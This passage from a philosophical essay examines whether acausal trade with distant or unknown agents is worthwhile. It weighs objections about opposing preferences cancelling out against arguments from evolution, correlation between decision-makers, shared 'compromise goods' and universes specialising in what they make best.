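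Suppose you do X because B would like it and it doesn't use up much. This is evidence that agents who think like you, possibly including C, also do small favours for distant strangers. So your act makes it more likely that C is being generous somewhere, even though C dislikes the act. You would have had the same evidence if you had refrained from X for C's sake, or even if you had weighed B's wishes against C's, found them equal and kept your unit, since you could then expect C to treat your wishes just as fairly.

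For agents who respond through resemblance, then, the critic was wrong to give B a responsiveness of 0.5 to X and C a responsiveness of −0.5. These agents respond to whether one takes distant agents' wishes into account. The case for that general policy therefore doesn't cancel out, but this doesn't support X, because the policy recommends X only if the agents it serves want X more than its opposite.

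### Agents too unusual to be expected

Armstrong's post concerns agents that nobody elsewhere would expect to exist. If you are a very unusual kind of agent, no causally disconnected agent knows that you exist, and you cannot tell it, so it has no reason to set anything aside for you. Your own existence may convince you that agents of your kind are more common than you would have guessed, but only others of your kind have the same evidence, so they are nearly the only ones who will trade with you because of it.

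An agent who makes decisions in an unusual way also faces no pressure to cooperate. Armstrong imagines a population of humans who all want the same thing and put one person in charge of everything. By coincidence, this person's way of making decisions has no connection with anybody else's. Distant agents treat humanity according to what they expect of humans in general, so the person in charge can ignore them without affecting how they behave. The other humans can't exploit this by appointing such a person on purpose, because outsiders could then expect the appointment. Armstrong concludes that if every existing agent is unusual enough, and their goals are different enough, there may be no acausal trade at all.

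If that is right, X is worth −1 even without C. B and C are equally unaware of the chooser, who is equally unaware of both.

Whether an agent's choice is evidence about strangers' choices depends on how the agent is unusual. The person in charge decides in an unusual way, which breaks the connection between their choice and strangers' choices. Someone who has very strange tastes but decides in a common way can still have many correlated partners. However, these partners won't guess those tastes and will rarely do anything that satisfies them, so the person would gain little from their cooperation.

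### Correlations that nobody can check

We can usually correct a mistaken belief about how two things are correlated by observing them. A researcher argued in 2024 that beliefs about how strongly one's own choice correlates with a given stranger's may never be corrected enough for different agents to agree on them.

Suppose Alice and Bob have each other's source code but can't work out in advance what it will do. Alice considers a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. She decides against it because patterns she has noticed in other programs lead her to predict that Bob would react badly. Bob, using different rules of thumb, had predicted that he would respond well. They fail to cooperate, and neither ever learns who was right, because Alice never made the commitment. This can happen repeatedly, even as both agents become excellent at predicting everything they can check.

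Talking might not help. If Alice announces that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut", Bob learns that her program produces that sentence. He still has to judge what the program would do if he said "coconut", using only his own rules of thumb. The agents could occasionally act at random to test more of their predictions, but a random defection might also wreck successful cooperation.

The researcher was nonetheless fairly optimistic, and put the chance that superintelligent agents would fail to coordinate for this reason at about 20%, assuming they wanted only to coordinate. Agents that are good at predicting mathematics may develop similar rules of thumb. Natural selection could also favour agents that agree about such things, though mostly for dealings between neighbours that can affect one another.

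A mathematical model illustrates how much can depend on the starting assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers two identical agents who regard themselves as part of the world they are trying to predict. Each starts with some degree of belief, α, that the other works the same way. If α is too low, specifically if

α ≤ m / (1 + m),

where m is the probability that a background prior gives to endless mutual defection, both agents always defect. If m were 0.25, for example, they would defect forever whenever α was 0.2 or less. If their belief in similarity is strong enough, they settle into cooperation. Both outcomes are stable given what the agents believe. The defectors really are identical, so a belief in their similarity would have been true, but they never act in a way that would reveal what they are missing.

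One argument for starting with a high α comes from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, because the same description covers both agents. The argument extends to trading partners if a single description of a way of deciding can be reused with different goals. In that case it gives some support to the idea that strangers think like us, and it is one of the few arguments that don't require observing them. It supports a like-minded B and a like-minded C equally.

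### A contract that nobody has to send

Some defenders think it is a mistake to start from two agents who model each other. One contributor to a discussion of acausal trade proposed that agents coordinate through contracts, which are small computations that several agents allow to influence their actions. A contract returns the same answers in every universe where someone runs it, just as 23 + 17 equals 40 no matter who adds the numbers or why. Two agents can therefore both know the contract perfectly while knowing almost nothing about each other.

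Laws, social norms and moral principles are everyday examples. Each governs a narrow part of many people's behaviour in the same way. Agents who can't communicate would have to find the same contract independently, and the contributor thought they might find it among the simple computations that any good learner comes across.

On this proposal, an agent chooses a contract according to its values but has to commit before it knows what the contract will require. Otherwise each agent would follow the contract only when it liked what it required. The contract doesn't need details about the agents who follow it, although it might need to account for how many there are. For example, the contract could be "if at least a fifth of the agents able to find this rule would follow it, spend 1% of your resources on what most of them want".

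Another participant asked how you can know that a giant, messy agent will follow the contract rather than let you waste your resources. The contributor replied that you don't have to establish that any particular agent complies, because the contract has to account for the whole class of agents who might. The participant also described a predictor in a region of the universe that has split off from ours, which gives $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000 and only $1,000 if you don't, and asked where the contract was in that case. The contributor said that your knowledge of the predictor serves as the contract, but agreed that the idea isn't very helpful there.

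The proposal answers part of the dilution objection, because many agents might examine the same short computation even though nobody could model an astronomical number of possible agents one at a time. But it doesn't answer the participant's question. I still need a reason to think that my following a contract is correlated with others following it, and s in the earlier calculation was the probability of that correlation. There are also many possible contracts. One that requires X is about as simple as one that forbids it, so agents who look for the simplest contract have no reason to prefer either. They might prefer one that more agents would be willing to sign.

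### What would settle the matter

It would help to have a theory of which similarities between agents make one agent's choice evidence about another's. Oesterheld doubts there is a simple one. He compares the problem to Kant's test of whether everyone could act on your maxim, which is hard to apply because nobody can say precisely which maxim an act expresses. But he thinks the problem about correlations has a correct solution, which would follow from a full account of how an agent should learn about a world that includes the agent itself. If the researcher who wrote about Alice and Bob is right, even ideal learners might disagree about the answer.

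Observation could also provide some evidence, but counting how often two agents agree isn't enough. Oesterheld points out that if two agents both make the same choice every time, the record shows no correlation, because neither agent's choice varies. A better test would give unfamiliar problems to reasoners who developed separately and have different goals, and measure how much knowing one reasoner's answer improves an observer's prediction of another's. AI systems are the obvious subjects, although systems trained on the same human writing would agree more than civilisations with nothing in common.

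If separate reasoners turned out to have little in common, s would be close to zero for strangers, and neither B nor C would give anyone a reason to act. If they converged strongly, a general policy of cooperating with distant agents would have much better support. It would then matter a great deal whether those agents want X, since agents can decide in similar ways and still disagree to any extent about apples.

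## What can be known about strangers' preferences

The critics' claim that opposed counterparties cancel requires strangers' preferences to be fairly evenly balanced. For example, the million agents in the dilution objection would together add 5 units to the value of X if they all wanted it. If some oppose X but are otherwise just like the rest, the million add 5 units times the difference between the share for and the share against. Since X uses up 1 unit, it breaks even when 60% want it and 40% want the opposite.

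If a coin toss had settled each agent's wish, the two sides would rarely be exactly equal, but the lead would typically be about a thousand agents out of the million, worth 0.005 units, and nobody could tell which side had it. So the critic's objection doesn't require perfect symmetry, and to answer it the defender needs some reason to expect a lopsided result.

### The orthogonality thesis

If the orthogonality thesis is true, even a brilliant agent could care about nothing except paperclips.

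Defenders of acausal trade need something like this thesis. Some moral realists, who believe moral facts are as real as scientific ones, expect every rational investigator to arrive at the same moral truths, which would leave hardly anything to trade. Oesterheld replies that decision theories are about achieving goals, not choosing them. He imagines twenty sadists playing a donation game in which the prizes are hours spent torturing someone. If they reason alike, each should cooperate, and the result is more torture. He also points out that the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik have very different values, though both take non-causal considerations seriously.

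Critics use the same thesis for the opposite purpose. If an intelligent agent can have any goal, learning that a stranger is intelligent gives no clue to whether it wants X.

But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that an outcome isn't necessarily unlikely just because few of the possible arrangements produce it. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers looked for designs that fly. Wings evolved because they were useful, even though very few possible genomes produce working ones. The same applies to goals. An agent that rewards people for keeping apples away from a certain spot is possible, but the critic also has to identify a process that would make such agents about as common as agents with the opposite preference.

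### Which strangers could trade at all

Many possible agents drop out before we compare their wishes. Oesterheld lists five preconditions for a partner in superrational cooperation.

1. It cares about the state of the world, and not only about its own experiences or conduct.
2. It cares about what happens in places where other cooperators live.
3. Other cooperators can work out its values in enough detail.
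4. They have the power to help it.
5. Everyone does better if they all help one another than if they all serve only themselves.

The first would exclude someone whose whole morality was a list of rules for their own behaviour. Oesterheld thinks few people are like this. In the survey of philosophers he cites, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, but 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The second is more demanding. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give little to save children far away, and they may care even less about what happens in other universes.

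To illustrate the fourth, Oesterheld invents the Namuhs, who reason about cooperation even more readily than we do but care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics, so we can do nothing for them. He also imagines a civilisation of superb mathematicians who want new theorems but would find any we could offer before we found it.

The hundred value systems with nothing in common met the fifth condition only because their returns diminished. If returns increase, sharing leaves each party with less of what it wants. Suppose a queen wants paperclips, a king in another universe wants staples, and each has 100 tons of steel. If output equals the square of the tons of steel used, the queen gets 2 × 50² = 5,000 paperclips when both monarchs split their steel evenly between the two products, and 100² = 10,000 when neither shares.

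The third precondition causes the most trouble for invented counterparties. A goal that takes a thousand arbitrary yes-or-no choices to specify is one of about 10³⁰¹ goals of that kind, and no stranger will guess it. An agent with only such a goal can't expect anyone to serve it unless somebody simulates the agent in detail, so the agent has little reason to cooperate. The counting argument gets its enormous numbers from these goals. Leaving them out removes C, which dislikes apples in a particular place, but it also removes B.

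### Two maps of value

A trader doesn't need to know a partner's values perfectly. People help one another even though they can't fully describe their own values. The question is how wrong a trader can be about a partner's values and still benefit the partner.

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a small omission can ruin the result. For example, a mind that shared every human value except a dislike of repetition might spend eternity replaying one excellent experience. If other creatures' values are also fragile, a gift based on a slightly wrong picture of those values may be almost worthless to them.

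Oesterheld's answer uses two imaginary maps, on which each point is a possible value system and similar systems lie close together. On the first map, the values that agents actually hold form small clusters separated by empty space. On the second, they fill a single compact region, with some parts denser than others.

Suppose the map is just a line, and everyone is content with anything within 1 unit of their ideal. You aim at 10 but land at 12. If people's ideals are bunched at 0, 10 and 20, this pleases nobody. But if their ideals are spread evenly from 0 to 20, you please everyone between 11 and 13, who are as numerous as the people between 9 and 11 whom you meant to help. The miss does no harm in this second case, because a cooperator doesn't have to help anyone in particular.

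Oesterheld thinks some of the gaps between moral views on Earth are historical accidents. Many people hold the moral views of the Quran and many hold those of the Bible, but few hold a mixture. Elsewhere, the Bible might have included a command to fast during Ramadan. He expects a large enough multiverse to contain all such variations, and thinks they are probably no rarer than the religions we know. That would fill the gaps, though a critic could use the same reasoning to argue that the multiverse also contains agents with opposing preferences. A compact range of values helps a defender only if some values in it are much more common than others.

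Oesterheld also doubts that values are as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests. He thinks a world of endlessly repeated happiness may be dull but is much better than a world full of suffering, though he admits his own priorities may influence this judgement. He adds that Yudkowsky was worried about AI systems that might not care about human values even if they understood them, whereas a cooperator already wants to help and only lacks knowledge of what others value.

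Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* is less encouraging, because it argues that on most plausible moral views, most of the value we could achieve lies in a narrow range of outcomes. If strangers' values are like this too, a gift based on guesswork will usually provide only a small part of the value that the same resources could have provided. Suppose that by giving up 1 unit, you can do something worth 50 units to a stranger if you get it exactly right. If your guess achieves only 2% of that, the stranger gets 1 unit and the exchange produces no gain. Values like these make trade with a stranger less valuable, but they don't imply that the stranger is an opponent.

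### Clues from evolution and from people

Oesterheld suggests studying the processes that produce values to find out which values are common among unknown entities, and using human values as a source of ideas about what to look for.

On conventional views of physics, almost all agents either evolved or descend from agents that did. Evolution gives creatures preferences that help them survive and reproduce. Holding a grudge, for instance, is useful only to animals that live among others and can recognise the ones who wronged them. Any species that builds a civilisation probably has to be social, so it may well have something like grudges and some idea of fair dealing.

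It is unclear how much this narrows down what strangers might want. In the discussion of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, one reader argued that evolution could have led humans to reproduce in several ways, including through social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another agreed that the details could vary but thought that these drives stabilise cooperation, which is useful anywhere. They could both be right, because very different instincts could serve the same function, as crab and mouse legs do. A trader who knows only that strangers have *some* notion of fairness has a reason to deal fairly, but still doesn't know what they would count as fair.

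To trade at a distance, we need to know what agents want to happen far away, which can differ from what they want nearby. For example, someone who favours legalising cannabis may still be annoyed when their daughter smokes it. According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about distant things more abstractly and focus more on their central features. Oesterheld thinks this may also be true of other evolved species. If so, their wishes about our world would be easier to satisfy, and they would seem less likely to have a strong opinion about apples in one particular spot.

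He draws on experiments by Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana, less climate change or more atheists. Participants supported policies that they thought would make future people more caring and moral, and gave much less weight to expected effects on crime, poverty or technology. If other species are similar, distant agents may mostly want us to be kind to each other.

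Oesterheld treats the result more as an illustration than as a guide. Kindness might have been a stand-in for total welfare, which the experimenters didn't ask about. Findings in social psychology often fail to replicate, and people may feel differently about aliens than about their own descendants. A devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would also disagree about what moral behaviour is.

The most relevant humans are those who already accept superrationality, but there are too few of them for a representative sample. Among philosophers, the strongest correlation that Oesterheld reports between an answer to Newcomb's problem and any other opinion is 0.15. LessWrong's users, who mostly give the answer that favours cooperation, are overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But they may be no more typical of later cooperators than computer users in 1970 were of those today.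 Strangers' values may also depend on more than evolution. Some civilisations destroy themselves before they have much influence, and others may be succeeded by artificial intelligences with different values from their makers'.

In its summary of the idea, CLR argues that we can ignore regions we can't say anything about and start from values on Earth. A television channel picked at random probably resembles some other channels, and our world probably resembles some other worlds. Human-like values therefore probably exist elsewhere, but this doesn't show that they are common, just as one cookery channel isn't evidence that most channels are about cooking. *Implications of ECL* argues more modestly for starting with human values because we can be surer that somebody holds them and can easily serve them by supporting people who do. In its later comments, CLR adds that if we help the value systems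 we know best, very different civilisations are also more likely to help the ones *they* know best.

### Where opposites balance and where they don't

Even this weak evidence bears on whether opposed wishes cancel. Oesterheld observes that loyalty to a particular group or creed is often no more common than opposition to it. Marxism, Islam and the United States have many admirers and many detractors, so it isn't clear that a compromise would favour any of them. If X favours one group or creed, the critic may be about right that the wishes for and against it cancel.

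Suffering seems different. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* had read about a wide range of moral philosophies and got the impression that none of them objected to reducing suffering, except in special cases such as retribution. Those philosophies are all human, but the imbalance doesn't have to be nearly total. Suppose that 30% of our million agents want less suffering here, 5% want more and the rest don't care. If X reduces suffering, they add 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 units to its value, which is more than X uses up.

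Almost any agent wants energy, materials and influence, since they are useful for almost any goal. But a distant agent benefits from resources we build up here only if whoever controls them uses them for something the agent values. Oesterheld therefore suggests increasing the capabilities of people whose wishes about what happens in distant places resemble those of many evolved agents, which again requires finding out what those wishes are.

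### Finding a few suitable partners

The defender who answered the counting argument by looking for one suitable partner proposed several ways to narrow the search.

One approach was to look for agents who are easy to satisfy partially. An agent might most want an intricate arrangement of molecules that nobody could guess, but still accept many granite spheres as a decent substitute. If many agents with different ideals share the same second best, one gift can partially satisfy them all. This would avoid the need to guess arbitrary details, though *No Easy Eutopia* gives some reason to doubt that easily pleased agents are common.

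The defender also thought that humans would be attractive trading partners, because many people would like to go on living after our universe runs down, and a partner elsewhere could continue their lives using a tiny share of its resources. The defender suggested searching universes whose physics we could analyse and whose inhabitants want things that are possible under our physics.

Others prefer trading partners more closely related to us, such as the inhabitants of other quantum branches. These branches share our past but can diverge enough for their inhabitants to want different things. Another participant suggested dealing with agents like our own possible AI descendants, since it is easier to work out an agent's code if you wrote its ancestor's.

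In the most favourable story of this kind, several factions on Earth can't agree about what to do with space, so each sends probes to its own distant region. Long after the probes have lost contact, their controllers simulate one another and conclude that each faction would be better off if they exchanged territories. They can't move, but each can do in its own region what the other would have done there. The controllers know what the other factions wanted when the probes left Earth, and may have seen old light from the regions where the others settled. They would have reason to doubt that a faction with the opposite wishes existed if nobody on Earth had heard of it.

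In general, the more a partner resembles you, the more you know about it, but the less likely it is to want something different. The factions avoid this problem because people who share a planet can still disagree a great deal.

A more ambitious proposal was to survey the technological species in the observable universe, or simulate the histories of many civilisations, and extrapolate to the rest. An actual survey would be much better evidence than one planet, but we have not yet found a second technological species.

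### What the search might yield

The commenter who made the counting argument wasn't persuaded, because even galaxies full of computers would fall far short of what the search requires. If a search takes 10 to the power of a billion steps and the computers can manage 10¹⁰⁰, the number of steps required has ten million times as many zeros as the number they can manage. The commenter also thought that the expected gain from each trade would be correspondingly small.

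This is a good answer to anyone who proposes to examine every possible goal. The filters are meant to avoid that, but they don't work without some knowledge of which preferences are common. To offer granite spheres in trade, for example, you have to know that more agents would accept them than object.

Someone who was asked for a concrete example of trade with a universe whose physics is completely unlike ours suggested an embassy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fifth of the multiverse consists of 100 simple universes whose inhabitants control unlimited computing power. One of these races loves diplomatic ritual and would like an ambassador in our universe. In return, it would create endless happy humans, which account for 20% of what you care about. Building the embassy is then worth 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.00008, or 0.008% of everything you value. A civilisation with a galaxy to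 spare could easily devote that share of its resources to an embassy. But the numbers and the love of ritual are all stipulated, and a critic could just as easily stipulate a race that detests embassies.

Sampling may encourage free-riding. In the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a critic argued that civilisations can't simulate everybody, so they would have to rely on statistics to trade. Each would then be tempted to take the general benefits without contributing, since most of its partners would never have simulated it in particular, and trade might break down. Someone replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times. Each could then reward only those it had seen rewarding others. But a million is only the average, so a civilisation of a kind that others seldom think to simulate could still cheat unnoticed.

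### What our universe is good at making

Some defenders hope that a trader can begin with physics instead of psychology, because we can investigate what our universe makes easily without knowing anything about strangers. *Universes can specialize*, a forum post from 2026, argues that differences between universes are the most important source of gains from trade. If ours is unusually good for making "diamonds", we should fill it with diamonds for those who love them, while universes better suited to our own wishes produce what we want.

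The trade also needs someone who wants the diamonds. One reader of the post doubted that we could learn other worlds' values without simulating whole civilisations. For example, we would have to know whether humans could have come to oppose slavery without some very specific religious beliefs. The same reader's guess at what our universe might be unusually well or badly suited for was a high density of independently evolved species.

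Specialisation might also bring smaller gains than the post suggests, since surroundings shape what creatures want. If diamond-lovers tend to evolve where diamonds are plentiful, they have less reason to trade for diamonds.

The post leaves some room for unusual preferences. If a tenth of universes are far better than the rest at producing most goods, the others may be most useful to agents who want some small structure placed in as many universes as possible. B, which wants apples, could be a trading partner of this kind if somebody found out about that preference.

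### Goods that many strangers want

An alternative is to make things that many different agents each value a little. This requires less knowledge, because one only has to guess where their wishes overlap.

Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. They all value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as flourishing civilisations, and don't care about simulations of anybody else. If they act alone, each person fills their own galaxy with simulations of themselves. If they all build flourishing civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off.

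With distant agents who respond only through correlation, the multiplier is the number of correlated agents who share your general values divided by the number who also share your private ones. If that ratio is 5,000 to 1, moving a dollar to the shared good is worthwhile if you value it more than 1/5,000 as much as the private one. Agents also have to be weighted by how strongly their choices correlate with yours. DiGiovanni suspects that we are mostly correlated with people who share our values, which would lower the multiplier. If our choices are a hundred times better evidence about those people than about others, it falls from 5,000 to 50. Writers at Forethought disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding are linked.

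Shared goods might be disappointing in other ways. Agents might agree on something you dislike, such as very harsh punishment for wrongdoers. Some people give a fixed share of their income to good causes however much good each dollar does, so a larger multiplier wouldn't change how much they give. If people's values had nothing in common, there would be no shared goods to make. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that some overlap will remain, and that most people's values aren't directly opposed.

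Universes could both specialise and make compromise goods, which serve several values at once, but people disagree about which matters more. *Universes can specialize* doubts that goods designed to satisfy several rigid goals, such as paperclips, staples and happiness, would be worth much. Emery Cooper, consulted for the paper, expected compromise goods to be "a big deal" because many values concern groups of complex minds and therefore overlap, but thought it plausible that universes with different physics would specialise as well. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* tentatively suggests that such interventions might matter 1.5 to 10 times more once this kind of cooperation is taken into account. Finnveden writes that it "seems hard to tell" about distant actors other than evolved aliens and AI systems with values their makers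 never intended.

### Is such a stranger still unknown?

We know something about an agent that evolved in a social species, has thought about cooperation at a distance and has wishes that outsiders could guess, even though we don't know who or where it is. Similarly, an insurer can know something about drivers in general without knowing a particular driver.

However, knowing about a kind of agent doesn't necessarily support a particular claim about one of its members. We know only that B wants X. If X is leaving an apple in a certain spot, learning more about evolved agents gives us less reason to expect that many of them want X or its opposite. If X is sparing animals from pain, the same knowledge may favour X even though we haven't identified anyone who would reward it. Defenders who appeal to evolution are therefore defending trade with a population, and their defence doesn't extend to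 every counterparty someone describes.

Evidence could resolve some of the disagreement. The most useful discovery would be a second intelligent species that evolved independently of us. The compact map would look much more plausible if that species cared about fairness and suffering in ways we could recognise, and the critic's picture would look much more plausible if its values were unrecognisable. Biologists could look for similar social instincts in animals whose common ancestor lived alone. Psychologists could repeat the studies of attitudes to future societies in many cultures, and ask about distant civilisations directly. They could also test whether the values of people from different traditions converge or diverge when they have time to reflect, and whether people who reason alike about Newcomb's problem tend to want the same things.

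For a particular X, it would help most to know how many agents actively want the opposite. Surveys usually measure support, but people who don't support something may not care about it either way. In the example of the million agents, an X that 25% want and 75% don't care about does better than one that 60% want and 40% oppose.
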